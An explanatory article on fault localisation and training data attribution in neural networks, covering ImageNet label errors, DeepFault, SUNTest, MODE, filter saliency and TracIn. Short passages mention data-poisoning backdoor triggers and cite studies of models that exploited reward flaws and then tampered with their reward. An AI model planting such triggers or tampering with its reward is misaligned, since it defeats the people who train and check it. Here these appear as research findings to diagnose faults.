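# Tracing training data to the internal units of a neural network to find the causes of faults

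## What it means to trace training data to a unit

A neural network computes its outputs using numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. When the trained network makes an error, an analyst who can read the weights can look for the cause both in the parts of the network that produced the wrong output and in the training examples that shaped those parts. A unit is any internal part of a network that an analyst can study on its own. Tracing training data to a unit means finding the examples responsible for its behaviour.

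The standard version of ImageNet, ImageNet-1k, holds over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. One class, "tiger cat", is meant for domestic cats with striped coats but also contains tigers. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images in this class. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of them as tigers, which the researchers take as an estimate of the real share, and only 6.9% as tiger cats. It classified most of the others as "tabby", a neighbouring class. ImageNet has a separate class for tigers, and OpenCLIP recognised 99.2% of the images in that class as tigers. Suppose a classifier trained on these labels receives a new photograph of a tiger and outputs "tiger cat".

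The wrong labels came from the way ImageNet was built. Its builders collected images from the web, and automated tools gave each one a preliminary label based on the text or category at its source. Crowd workers then confirmed whether the named object was in the picture, without being offered alternatives such as "tiger". *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports the same pattern among other animals. Of the wildlife images checked, 12.3% had wrong labels, and only two of 50 images in the class "black-footed ferret" showed that species. Almost all the rest showed pet ferrets indoors. Errors of this kind are worse for a network than random noise because they repeatedly push the same weights in the same direction.

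Some evidence suggests that networks absorb a dataset's labelling habits. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which are held back from training to measure accuracy, for 625 classes. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6.0 percentage points under the corrected labels, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier that had learned from ImageNet's own labels, fell by 0.1. On the 1,894 images where a single corrected label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%. The models differ in many ways besides their training labels, so the comparison is only suggestive, and it does not identify any unit or training sample responsible for the difference.

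### Three questions

For the misread tiger, the analyst has three things to find out:

1. Which units took part in the error?
2. Which training samples shaped those units?
3. Would the error have disappeared if those samples had been missing from training?

The training samples that shaped a unit may not be the cause of an error the unit took part in. Suppose the classifier has a unit that is active on stripes, and switching it off (an ablation) removes the wrong output "tiger cat". The unit contributed to the error, but it may still be a good stripe detector that the network built from thousands of correctly labelled images of zebras, tabbies and tigers. The fault may lie in the weights that connect stripes to "tiger cat". In that case, deleting the samples that shaped the stripe detector would damage the network and might leave the error in place.

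*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes component attribution, which scores how much each internal part of a model contributes to an output, from data attribution, which scores how much each training sample contributes. Both usually score contributions to the whole model's output. To learn which samples shaped a particular unit, the analyst has to replace that output with a measure of the unit itself. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this with a probe function, a differentiable score of how well the unit does its supposed job.

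### What a unit computes, and how a sample changes it

The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number that it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of $\sigma$, called ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In image networks, early layers detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. The last layer has one neuron per class, and a function called softmax turns these neurons' sums into probabilities.

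Training compares these probabilities with the label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the label a low probability. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one sample $z$, with all weights written as $\theta$ and the step size (the learning rate) as $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

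In practice one step averages over a batch of samples, and each sample contributes its own term to the average.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight $w_i$ is $\delta x_i$, where $x_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's weighted sum. A sample therefore changes the neuron's weights in proportion to the inputs that the neuron received from that sample. For a class neuron under the usual classification loss, $\delta$ is the predicted probability of the class, minus 1 if the label names that class.

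As an invented example, suppose a half-trained network gives a tiger photograph a probability of 0.90 for "tiger" and 0.05 for "tiger cat", the stripe neuron's activation is 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. With the correct label, the weight from stripes to "tiger" rises by $0.1 \times 0.10 \times 2 = 0.02$. With the label "tiger cat", that weight falls by 0.18, and the weight from stripes to "tiger cat" rises by 0.19. At this point in training, one wrong label cancels nine correct ones, because the network already gives "tiger" a high probability and the wrong label therefore produces a large $\delta$.

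The stripe neuron changes as well. The chain rule carries the error signal backwards through the layers, so a wrong label also alters units far below the output. Because each update changes the weights used for the next sample, a sample's effect depends on when in training it came.

### Attention heads, and neurons with several meanings

Many current networks are transformers, which split a text into tokens or an image into patches and keep a running list of activations for each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the two main kinds of component. Blocks of neurons transform the activations at one position, and attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares queries with keys to get attention weights, then adds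 the weighted mix of values to the activations at the receiving position. The best-studied example is the induction head. When A appears again in a text where it was earlier followed by B, this head raises the probability of B. A head is a larger unit than a neuron, with several matrices of learned weights, but the same gradient steps shape both.

A single neuron is often a poor unit of analysis because it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues set a demanding test, under which a neuron counts as polysemantic only if it is strongly active on two concepts and changing its activation alters the behaviour that goes with each. If the stripe neuron were also active on printed barcodes, the samples that shaped it would include many barcodes that are irrelevant to the tiger, and switching it off would harm the network's performance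 on both tigers and barcodes.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. For example, the joint activations of two neurons are points in a plane, where three concepts can have directions 120 degrees apart. If these lie at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, the second neuron's activation rises by half a unit for either of the first two concepts. Its activation alone cannot distinguish them, but the two neurons' activations together can. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which neurons acquired several meanings even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

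Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the directions. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that reads a layer's activations $h$, converts them into a much longer list of variables $z$, and reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises activity, so that only a few of the variables are active on any input. Each variable is an SAE feature, and many features are easier to interpret than neurons. For tracing data they have a drawback that neurons and heads lack: the feature belongs to the auxiliary network, which someone trained afterwards, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of SAEs. An analyst who asks which samples produced a feature has two training processes to think about.

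### The counterfactual standard

What would count as proof that a sample caused a fault? The standard answer is leave-one-out retraining: train again without the sample and compare. Let $M$ be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of "tiger cat" for the test photograph or the activation of one unit. Let $\theta$ be the weights after training on everything, and $\theta_{-j}$ the weights after training without sample $j$. The effect of the sample is

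$$M(\theta) - M(\theta_{-j})$$

and a positive value means that its presence raised $M$.

Applying this to every sample of a large dataset is infeasible. ImageNet-1k would need more than a million complete training runs, one for each image. Random differences between runs, such as in data order, can also hide the effect of a single image, so a careful comparison would need either several runs per image or identical seeds and data order.

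Removing samples one at a time can also give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this leave-one-out method overlooks interactions between samples. If the ImageNet class "tiger cat" has about 1,300 training images, as "laptop" and "notebook" each do, some 300 of them are tigers. When one is removed, the other 300 or so still push the same weights the same way, so each gets a score near zero, although together they may well cause the error. The analyst would have to remove groups of samples, and $n$ samples form $2^n$ possible groups.

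Researchers rank samples with an estimate that takes less compute than retraining, and retrain only as a final check. One such estimate, the influence function, uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to approximate the effect of reweighting a sample. The estimates are rough. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) compared them with actual retraining on random halves of four image datasets and found average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.50.

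Retraining can also show that samples affect how fast a unit forms without being necessary for it to form. Chen and colleagues ranked samples by their estimated influence on induction heads in small language models, then trained again without the contribution of the top-ranked ones, which made up at most 10% of the data. The heads formed later or more weakly, while leaving out random samples made almost no difference. But the heads eventually reached comparable strength with or without the top-ranked samples.

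### Which faults have a cause in the data

Five kinds of fault are in scope:

- Wrong labels, as with the tigers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) already treated errors in ImageNet's training labels as well known. They turn up in much simpler data too: Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by each sample's influence on its own loss, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous.
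- Planted triggers. An attacker adds samples that carry a mark, such as a small coloured square, together with a false label. The trained network behaves normally until the mark appears.
- Spurious cues. Every label is correct, but an irrelevant detail goes along with it. One building in Buenos Aires fills 34 of the 50 "planetarium" validation images in ImageNet and, according to Kisel and colleagues, appears many times in the training set as well. A network could do well on that class by recognising the one building.
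- Memorised samples. The network stores particular examples where it should have learned a rule. A language model may repeat private text. In ImageNet some validation images are exact copies of training images, so a classifier that has merely stored them looks better than it is.
- Harmful fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to exploit simple flaws in their reward went on to more serious misbehaviour, including tampering with the reward itself.

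Deleting training samples does not fix bugs in the training code, such as a badly chosen learning rate that makes activations explode. It also does not fix hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, which corrupt a weight or a calculation regardless of the data.

### Two lines of work

The search for the units responsible for a fault comes from software engineering. Since the early 2000s, fault localisation tools for ordinary programs have ranked lines of code by how much more often failing tests execute them than passing tests do. From 2019 researchers applied the idea to neural networks, beginning with DeepFault, which ranks neurons in a similar way. Practice seems to lag behind. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, found that the available tools can reveal a problem but seldom its cause. They interviewed only four people,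 all academic researchers, so the study is weak evidence about industry. One of the four had noticed poor accuracy on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, found datasets with more such names, and retrained. This interviewee made an informed guess at the cause, without inspecting units or scoring samples.

Training data attribution is older and comes from statistics. Hampel in 1974 and Cook in 1977 worked out how strongly single observations affect a fitted model, and Zhang and colleagues trace leave-one-out to a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017. The quanda software's documentation page *What is Training Data Attribution?* lists several families of methods developed since. Some estimate the result of retraining, some add up each sample's contribution to the drop in loss during training, and some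 look for training samples that the model represents similarly to the test sample.

Most work that joins the two lines of research dates from 2025 and 2026. An experiment by Adam and colleagues, cited in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), gives reason to think that they belong together. In a transformer that had learned two separate arithmetic tasks, the influence of one sample on another reflected which of the network's internal circuits each relied on, even though the influence scores were computed from gradients, without information about where the circuits were.

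## Finding the units implicated in a fault

Fault localisation in ordinary programs depends on a record of which lines of code each test ran. A neural network has no equivalent record, because every neuron computes something for every input, so researchers need another sign that a unit was involved in a failure.

### Hit counts and suspiciousness

The simplest sign is a high activation. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, built their tool on it. DeepFault takes a trained network and a set of labelled test inputs. For each input and each hidden neuron, it records whether the neuron's activation exceeded a fixed threshold and whether the network classified the input correctly. Every neuron ends up with four counts, called its hit spectrum:

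- $a_f$: failed inputs on which the neuron was active
- $a_s$: successful inputs on which it was active
- $n_f$: failed inputs on which it was inactive
- $n_s$: successful inputs on which it was inactive

The four add up to the number of tests. DeepFault leaves out the input layer, whose neurons only hold pixel values, and the output layer, whose neurons mostly add up the activations of the last hidden layer. A formula from program debugging then turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Eniser and colleagues tried three:

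$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{a_f/(a_f+n_f)}{a_f/(a_f+n_f) + a_s/(a_s+n_s)}$$

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f+n_f)(a_f+a_s)}}$$

$$D^* = \frac{a_f^{\,*}}{a_s+n_f}$$

The star in $D^*$ is an exponent, here set to 3. All three scores rise with a unit's activity on failures and fall with its activity on successes.

Suppose 20 of 100 tests fail. Neuron 1 is active on 18 of the 20 failing tests and 20 of the 80 passing tests, neuron 2 is active on every test, and neuron 3 is active on only one test, which fails.

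| Neuron | $a_f$ | $a_s$ | $n_f$ | $n_s$ | Tarantula | Ochiai | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 265 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Neuron 1 is active on 90% of failures and 25% of successes, so its Tarantula score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.25) = 0.78. Neuron 2 is active on all the failures but scores lower because it is active on every test, so its activity doesn't distinguish failures from successes. The formulas disagree widely on Neuron 3. Tarantula ranks it first because of a single test, while the other two penalise it for being inactive on 19 failures.

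DeepFault ranks the neurons by score, breaks ties in favour of deeper layers, and keeps the top $k$. It keeps several because many neurons contribute to each output. The researchers made the counts separately for each class because images of the same class produce similar patterns of activity.

The last step of DeepFault is meant to show that the chosen neurons matter. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. For each suspicious neuron, DeepFault computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which indicates how to change the image to excite that neuron. It then changes the pixels in the direction of the average gradient, by at most 10% of their range. If the network misclassifies the altered image, Eniser and colleagues count that as evidence that the neurons are implicated in the fault.

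### What happens when suspicious neurons are excited

The researchers tested six small networks. Three were fully connected networks that classified the handwritten digits of MNIST with 95% to 96.6% accuracy. The other three were convolutional networks that classified the tiny colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 70% to 76% accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also excited randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers much like the suspicious ones.

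In the first MNIST network, accuracy on the altered images fell to 16% when they were made to excite the single neuron that Ochiai ranked highest, against 59% for one random neuron. With ten neurons the figures were 20% and 75%. The alterations were small, at about 5% of the greatest possible total change. On CIFAR-10 the outcome depended on the formula. In the first of those networks, with ten neurons, accuracy fell to 20% under Tarantula and 16% under Ochiai, against 79% for random neurons. Under $D^*$ it stayed at 90%, so exciting random neurons lowered accuracy more than exciting the ones $D^*$ picked. Eniser and colleagues suggest this is because, in the CIFAR-10 network they examined, $D^*$ favoured early layers, whose neurons have less effect on the final decision.

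They conclude that the suspicious neurons' weights are "insufficiently trained". The experiment doesn't establish that, because it changes the inputs, not the neurons. It shows that a strongly excited neuron can push the network to a wrong answer, but a well-trained stripe detector would do the same if somebody altered a photograph of a horse until the detector became highly active. The pixel changes also raised the activations of neurons further down the ranking, so the effect can't be attributed to the selected neurons alone.

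Later versions of DeepFault kept this kind of test. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, look for suspicious paths through the layers, on the grounds that errors propagate from neuron to neuron. They first find the neurons that contributed most to an output, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the network's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer:

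$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j} z_{jk}} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in one layer, and $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ in the layer below to neuron $k$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The method then applies suspiciousness formulas to the relevant neurons. It synthesises images that excite the neurons on a suspicious path one at a time, keeping the earlier neurons active while it works on the next.

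With Tarantula, this version reached an average fault detection rate of 96.75% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. The comparison is hard to interpret because the best rate was only 60.61% when Hashemifar and colleagues used ordinary gradient ascent on their paths instead of the staged kind. Changing how the images were altered moved the rate by about 36 points, so the rate probably depends on the image generator at least as much as on the choice of neurons.

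In 2025, Rashedi and Schupp's *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* used suspicious neurons only to make adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a network, and not to diagnose faults. The method computes the counts for a whole layer at once, for one target class, and cuts the network off above that layer so that the gradients take less computation. On two fully connected networks, it produced 9,000 adversarial images in about a second, while an updated DeepFault took 322 and 495 seconds. The attacks are weaker when the cut-off network is small. On MobileNet-V3, a larger image classifier, 6.7% of the altered images ended up in the target class when the cut-off network had 464 parameters, and 60.2% when it had 925,856.

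### Activity as a symptom

All these methods rely on the inference that a neuron active during a failure probably helped to cause it, but the neuron may be active for another reason. For example, blurred photographs are hard to classify, so a neuron that detects motion blur will be active on many failures and few successes. Every formula above will give this neuron a high score, even though it may have nothing to do with the errors. It may even prevent some errors, if later layers use it to discount unreliable edges, and then switching it off would make the network worse.

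Wrong labels cause a related problem, because the formulas use the labels to determine which inputs failed. If the test set repeats the mistake in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, a correct output of "tiger" for a mislabelled tiger counts as a failure, and the formulas mark the neurons that recognised the tiger as suspicious.

To tell whether a unit causes an error or is only a symptom of it, researchers have to change the unit and see whether the error goes away. Guo, Tao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a tool called SUNTest, described in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*. Unlike DeepFault, SUNTest counts activity on the training inputs to find errors that the network learned, considers only the last fully connected layer before the output, and gives each neuron its own activation threshold, because a single threshold suits some neurons badly. Each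 threshold is the average of the output values the neuron produces most often.

Guo and colleagues then reversed the sign of the suspicious neurons' weights and measured the error rate again. They tested eight image classifiers, each on five test sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial images in different proportions. Reversing the most suspicious 10% of neurons lowered the error rate by 2.9 percentage points on average, and reversing the most suspicious 20% lowered it by 2.0. Reversing much larger shares raised the error rate sharply. For one MNIST network, tested on a mix with 20% adversarial images, the error rate fell from 27.0% to 25.4% when they reversed 10% of the neurons, but rose to 87.8% when they reversed 60%. The researchers acknowledge that the suspicious neurons may also help to classify other inputs.

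The 2.9 points are weaker evidence than they look, because Guo and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. They compared their selection with those of DeepFault and another method, NNSlicer, and beat both by about a point. A random control matters here because an attacker tunes adversarial images to a network's exact weights, so almost any change to the network may stop some of them from working. The same MNIST network misclassified every image in the purely adversarial set, so its error there could only fall. It fell to 87.2% with 10% of the neurons reversed. With 60% reversed, it was still below 100%, at 91.8%, although the network was close to useless on ordinary images.

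A 12.8-point fall in error on adversarial images would by itself lower the error on a mix containing 20% of them by about 2.6 points, but the mix improved by only 1.65 points. If the adversarial images in the mix behaved like those tested alone, the error on ordinary images must have risen by about one point. The same calculation gives a rise for seven of the eight networks, though for one of the seven it is negligible. This suggests that reversing the suspicious neurons mostly disrupted the attacks and did little to correct the networks' mistakes on ordinary images.

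SUNTest is mainly meant to generate test images, and for that it may be enough to find neurons that reflect a fault without causing it. It mutates images with noise, blur, rotation and similar changes, and keeps the mutants that excite suspicious neurons or differ from the errors already found. Averaged over six ways of picking the starting images, it found between 100 and 310 more error-causing images per network than three rival generators. However, it found fewer than all three when every method started from images chosen by DeepGini, which picks inputs on which the network is unsure. Retraining on SUNTest's images raised accuracy by up to 8.04% more than retraining on the rivals' images did. This shows that the images are useful for training, which would be true whether the neurons that guided the search caused the errors or were only associated with them.

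### Planted faults and repairs

Another way to test a ranking is to damage specific neurons and see whether the method finds them. *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks that control machines. One example is adaptive cruise control, in which a network reads the speeds and positions of two cars and sets the acceleration of the one behind.

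Hit counts need two changes to work here. First, nobody can say whether a single acceleration command was correct, so Lyu and colleagues judge the whole drive against a formal rule, such as keeping the cars at least 10 units apart. A drive that breaks the rule counts as a failed test. Second, their tool, Tactical, finds when the violation begins and uses only the neuron activity before then, since later activity can't have caused it.

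The other change is to the definition of an active neuron, because a failure usually comes from a sequence of commands. Tactical offers eight definitions. Under some, a neuron is active if its output exceeds a threshold or ranks among the highest in its layer, either at one instant or for a whole interval. Others require the output to rise or fall by a set amount, or to keep moving in one direction. A neuron whose output jumps just before the brakes should have come on can therefore stand out even if its output is never high. The counts then go into the usual formulas, including Tarantula, Ochiai and $D^*$.

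Lyu and colleagues built 3,504 benchmarks by injecting faults into eight controllers, and report that Tactical located the faults better than random selection. A repair program that started from the neurons Tactical found also improved the controllers. Because the researchers knew where the faults were, this is better evidence for hit counts than any of the experiments with altered images. But the result may not apply to faults learned in training. The controllers were tiny, with 15 to 60 hidden neurons, and each injected fault sits in one place by design, whereas training on a few hundred mislabelled tiger images changes weights in every layer.

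Repair tools permanently change the implicated units. Hashemifar and colleagues describe one called NNrepair. For each class, it collects the on-off patterns that many correctly classified inputs share in a given layer. When the network misclassifies an input, NNrepair compares the input's pattern with the one for the correct class, treats the neurons that differ as possibly faulty, and modifies their outputs to match. To keep the problem manageable, it repairs a separate expert network for each class and combines the experts.

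A successful repair proves that the changed units can influence the error, but not that the fault was in those units, because changes in many parts of a network can compensate for a mistake elsewhere. For example, if the weight from stripes to "tiger cat" is too high, strengthening a different cue for "tiger" will also fix the output.

### Blaming the filters for a single image

Hit counts need many failures before they can say anything. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, start from a single misclassified image and ask which weights the error is most sensitive to. They take the gradient of the loss for that image with its correct label, ignore the signs, and average the magnitudes over each convolutional filter. A filter is a small grid of weights that an image network slides across its input to detect one pattern. For filter $k$ with the set of weights $\alpha_k$:

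$$s_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Ranking filters by $s_k$ would nearly always pick early ones. Edge and texture detectors respond to almost every picture, and small changes to them spread through all the later layers. So Levin and colleagues standardise the score, using the filter's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over a validation set:

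$$\hat s_k = \frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A high value means the loss on this image depends on the filter much more than usual. The images must come from outside the training set, because a fully trained network has gradients close to zero on its training data. Misclassified images had higher scores on average than correctly classified ones, especially in the deeper layers.

The researchers then tested the effect of switching filters off, with the random control that SUNTest lacks. For every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gets wrong, they set that image's most salient filters to zero. Zeroing 100 of them reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Zeroing the least salient filters did not affect that confidence. Confidence in the correct class rose most with about 20 filters off, then declined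 as the zeroed filters began to include ones the network needed. Zeroing about 30 filters, roughly 0.1% of the total, corrected the most labels, for 12% of the images.

So the salient filters contributed to the errors, but for the other 88% of images, removing them was not enough to correct the answer. This is unsurprising because a gradient describes the effect of small adjustments, and switching a filter off is a large one. The score also does not account for the sign of the gradient, so some of the selected filters may have needed strengthening.

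In a gentler experiment, Levin and colleagues took one gradient step on a single misclassified image and allowed only some filters to change. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network. They treat this result as a sanity check. It is partly built into the method, which selects filters with unusually large gradients, because a step of fixed length is expected to reduce the loss more when the weights that may move have larger gradients. The more informative finding is that updating the salient filters on one image corrected more images with similar saliency profiles than updating random or least salient filters did. These other images came from a separately collected test set, and the network had also misclassified them.

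The neighbours usually involved the same two classes, confused in either direction. A Great Pyrenees mistaken for a kuvasz, another large white dog, matched other such mistakes as well as kuvaszes mistaken for Great Pyrenees. Some of this probably also follows from the arithmetic, because the error signal starts at the output neurons of the two confused classes, and without signs the two directions look alike. Other similarities are harder to explain this way. One group consisted of beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or with their legs out of view, and leg length is a main difference between the breeds.

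One example comes close to linking a fault with its data. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a great white shark a 78% probability of being a killer whale and only 4% for the correct class. Levin and colleagues traced the scores of the ten most salient filters back to the pixels that drove them, which showed a seal and a boat. Masking the seal did not correct the answer, but masking the boat as well raised "great white shark" to 44% and lowered "killer whale" to 24%. When they pasted the same region into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. ImageNet's pictures of killer whales often include man-made structures that resemble the boat, so the network may have learned a spurious cue from them. The researchers noticed this resemblance by looking through the pictures, and did not measure which training images had shaped the ten filters.

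### From faulty features to new training data

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) considered it impossible to fix a network by editing individual weights. Their method, *MODE*, published a year before DeepFault, uses information about units to choose extra training images that would correct the faulty features.

MODE first chooses a layer. It freezes the network up to a hidden layer, attaches a new output layer there, trains only the new layer, and tests the result. It repeats this layer by layer and chooses the point where a further layer makes little difference to the results. MODE then uses the weight from each neuron in the chosen layer to a label, scaled to between −1 and 1, as a measure of the neuron's importance for that label. Ma and colleagues call the set of these values a heat map.

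For a label that the network handles badly, such as the digit 1, MODE makes one heat map for images correctly classified as 1 and another for images of other digits misclassified as 1. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the features that matter mainly for the mistakes. MODE then scores each candidate image by the dot product of its activations with a difference map like this one, which measures how strongly the image shows those features. In this case it gives priority to images of 1 that lack the faulty features, so that the network learns to recognise the digit without them. If the network has instead overfitted to its training examples, MODE selects images with the features those examples lacked. For example, one network had seen mostly small zeros and misread large ones, so it needed large zeros in its training data.

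Only a quarter of the added images come from this selection. The rest are random, because adding too many selected images makes the network overfit to the problem label. For the digit 1, adding 500 selected and 1,500 random images raised accuracy from 81% to 91%. Retraining on the misclassified images alone lowered accuracy to 77%.

Across 15 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, accuracy on the problem label rose from 75% to 93% on average. On five CIFAR-10 networks, it rose from 75% to 91%. Ma and colleagues had deliberately trained these networks on only 30% of the data, which left much room for improvement, and most of their comparisons are with artificially generated images. The fairest test of the selection is a smaller experiment that compared 1,000 images chosen by MODE with 1,000 chosen at random from the same reserve. For one fault in a face recognition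 network, accuracy on the problem label rose from 65% to 84% with MODE's images and to 72% with the random ones. For an age classifier, it rose from 13% to 38% with MODE's images and to 33% with the random ones. The internal analysis seems to help, but by a margin that varies considerably between tasks.

MODE selects new training data rather than tracing a fault to the existing data. In one example, its heat map shows that a network had overfitted to sevens written with a cross-bar, but the method does not identify the training images responsible. The same dot product could rank the existing images by how strongly they show a cross-bar. However, a high-scoring image may not have shaped the neurons involved, because images that the network already classified correctly and confidently when it trained on them hardly changed the weights.

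## Adding up each sample's updates to a unit during training

A training image can directly affect a neuron only by changing the neuron's weights. Under plain gradient descent, these changes add up, so an analyst who has recorded them can calculate how much each image contributed to each weight.

### Itemising a unit's weights

Take a unit whose weighted sum is $s = w\cdot x$, leaving out the constant to keep the formulas short. If training uses one sample per step, step $t$ adds $-\eta_t\delta_t x_t$ to the weights, where $x_t$ is the unit's input and $\delta_t$ the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$. After $T$ steps:

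$$w_T = w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\delta_t\,x_t$$

This equation is exact. Grouping its terms by sample splits the final weights into their starting values and the amount that each sample added or took away. Multiplying both sides by a new input $x$ splits the weighted sum in the same way:

$$w_T\cdot x = w_0\cdot x - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\delta_t\,(x_t\cdot x)$$

A sample's share is large if the network made a large error on it during training and the sample's input to the unit resembles the new one. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) develops this second form for whole layers. It treats a trained layer as a memory that stores every training input with its error signal and weights each entry by its similarity to the new input. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) restates the result and concludes that such layers never forget a training input.

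A trained network's weights hold only the total of the updates made to them. If one sample raises a weight by 0.1 and another lowers it by 0.1, the final weight shows neither change, so the analyst needs a record of each sample's updates made during training.

In a deep network, the unit's inputs come from earlier layers that also change during training. The second equation still holds if $x$ is the input that the unit receives in the finished network, but it omits each sample's effect on the earlier layers. An image could change what the stripe neuron responds to by changing those layers, even if it left the neuron's own weights unchanged.

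### Why a record of updates is not a counterfactual

Suppose a linear unit, whose activation is its weighted sum, starts with weights (0, 0). The learning rate is 0.25 and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-\text{target})^2$, so $\delta$ is the activation minus the target. The unit trains once on each of three samples, in the order A, B, C. Sample C's target should be 1, but it is mislabelled as 0.

| Sample | Input | Target | Activation before the step | Change to the weights | Contribution on input (1,1) |
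|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | (+0.25, 0) | +0.25 |
| B | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | (0, +0.25) | +0.25 |
| C | (1,1) | 0 | 0.5 | (−0.125, −0.125) | −0.25 |

The final weights are (0.125, 0.125), and the activation on input (1,1) is 0.25, which equals the sum of the last column.

If we train again without A, B moves the weights to (0, 0.25), so the activation on C is 0.25 instead of 0.5. C's error is half as large, and its update lowers the activation by only 0.125. The final activation on (1,1) is 0.125. Removing A therefore changes the activation by 0.125, half of A's amount in the itemisation. In the full run, A's update increased C's error, which made C's update larger and cancelled half of A's contribution.

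The same happens to B. For C, removal and itemisation give the same value, because no later step depends on C. The effects of removing each sample are therefore 0.125, 0.125 and −0.25. These add up to zero, but the activation is 0.25, so the effects of single removals aren't shares of the activation.

With a learning rate of 0.75, the record would show the wrong direction for A's effect. It would list +0.75 for A, but A's presence would lower the final activation by 0.375 because C would then overcorrect. The order also matters. If C came first at the original learning rate, the untrained unit would already output C's incorrect target of 0, and C would change nothing.

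The record describes what moved the weights in one training run. Removing a sample would also have changed every later step, so calculating whether the fault would still have occurred requires differentiating through the whole run or training again without that sample.

### TracIn: the same sum for a test loss

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, applied this bookkeeping to the loss on a test sample. Their method, TracIn, looks at each step that used the training sample $z$ and measures how far the loss on the test sample $z'$ fell:

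$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(\theta_t,z')-\ell(\theta_{t+1},z')\big]$$

Scores measure the drop in loss, so a sample that lowered the loss has a positive score. The scores of all training samples add up to the total drop in loss between the start and end of training.

If the test sample for the unit above is (1,1) with its correct target of 1, the loss on it falls from 0.5 to 0.281 during training. A lowers the loss by 0.219, B lowers it by 0.156, and C raises it by 0.156. A scores higher than B even though both added the same amount to the activation, because the squared loss falls faster when the output is further from the target.

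The ideal version is impractical because the analyst would have to choose the test samples before training. TracIn therefore uses an approximation. A step on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$. For a small step, the change in the test loss is close to the dot product of this vector with the test loss's own gradient, so:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

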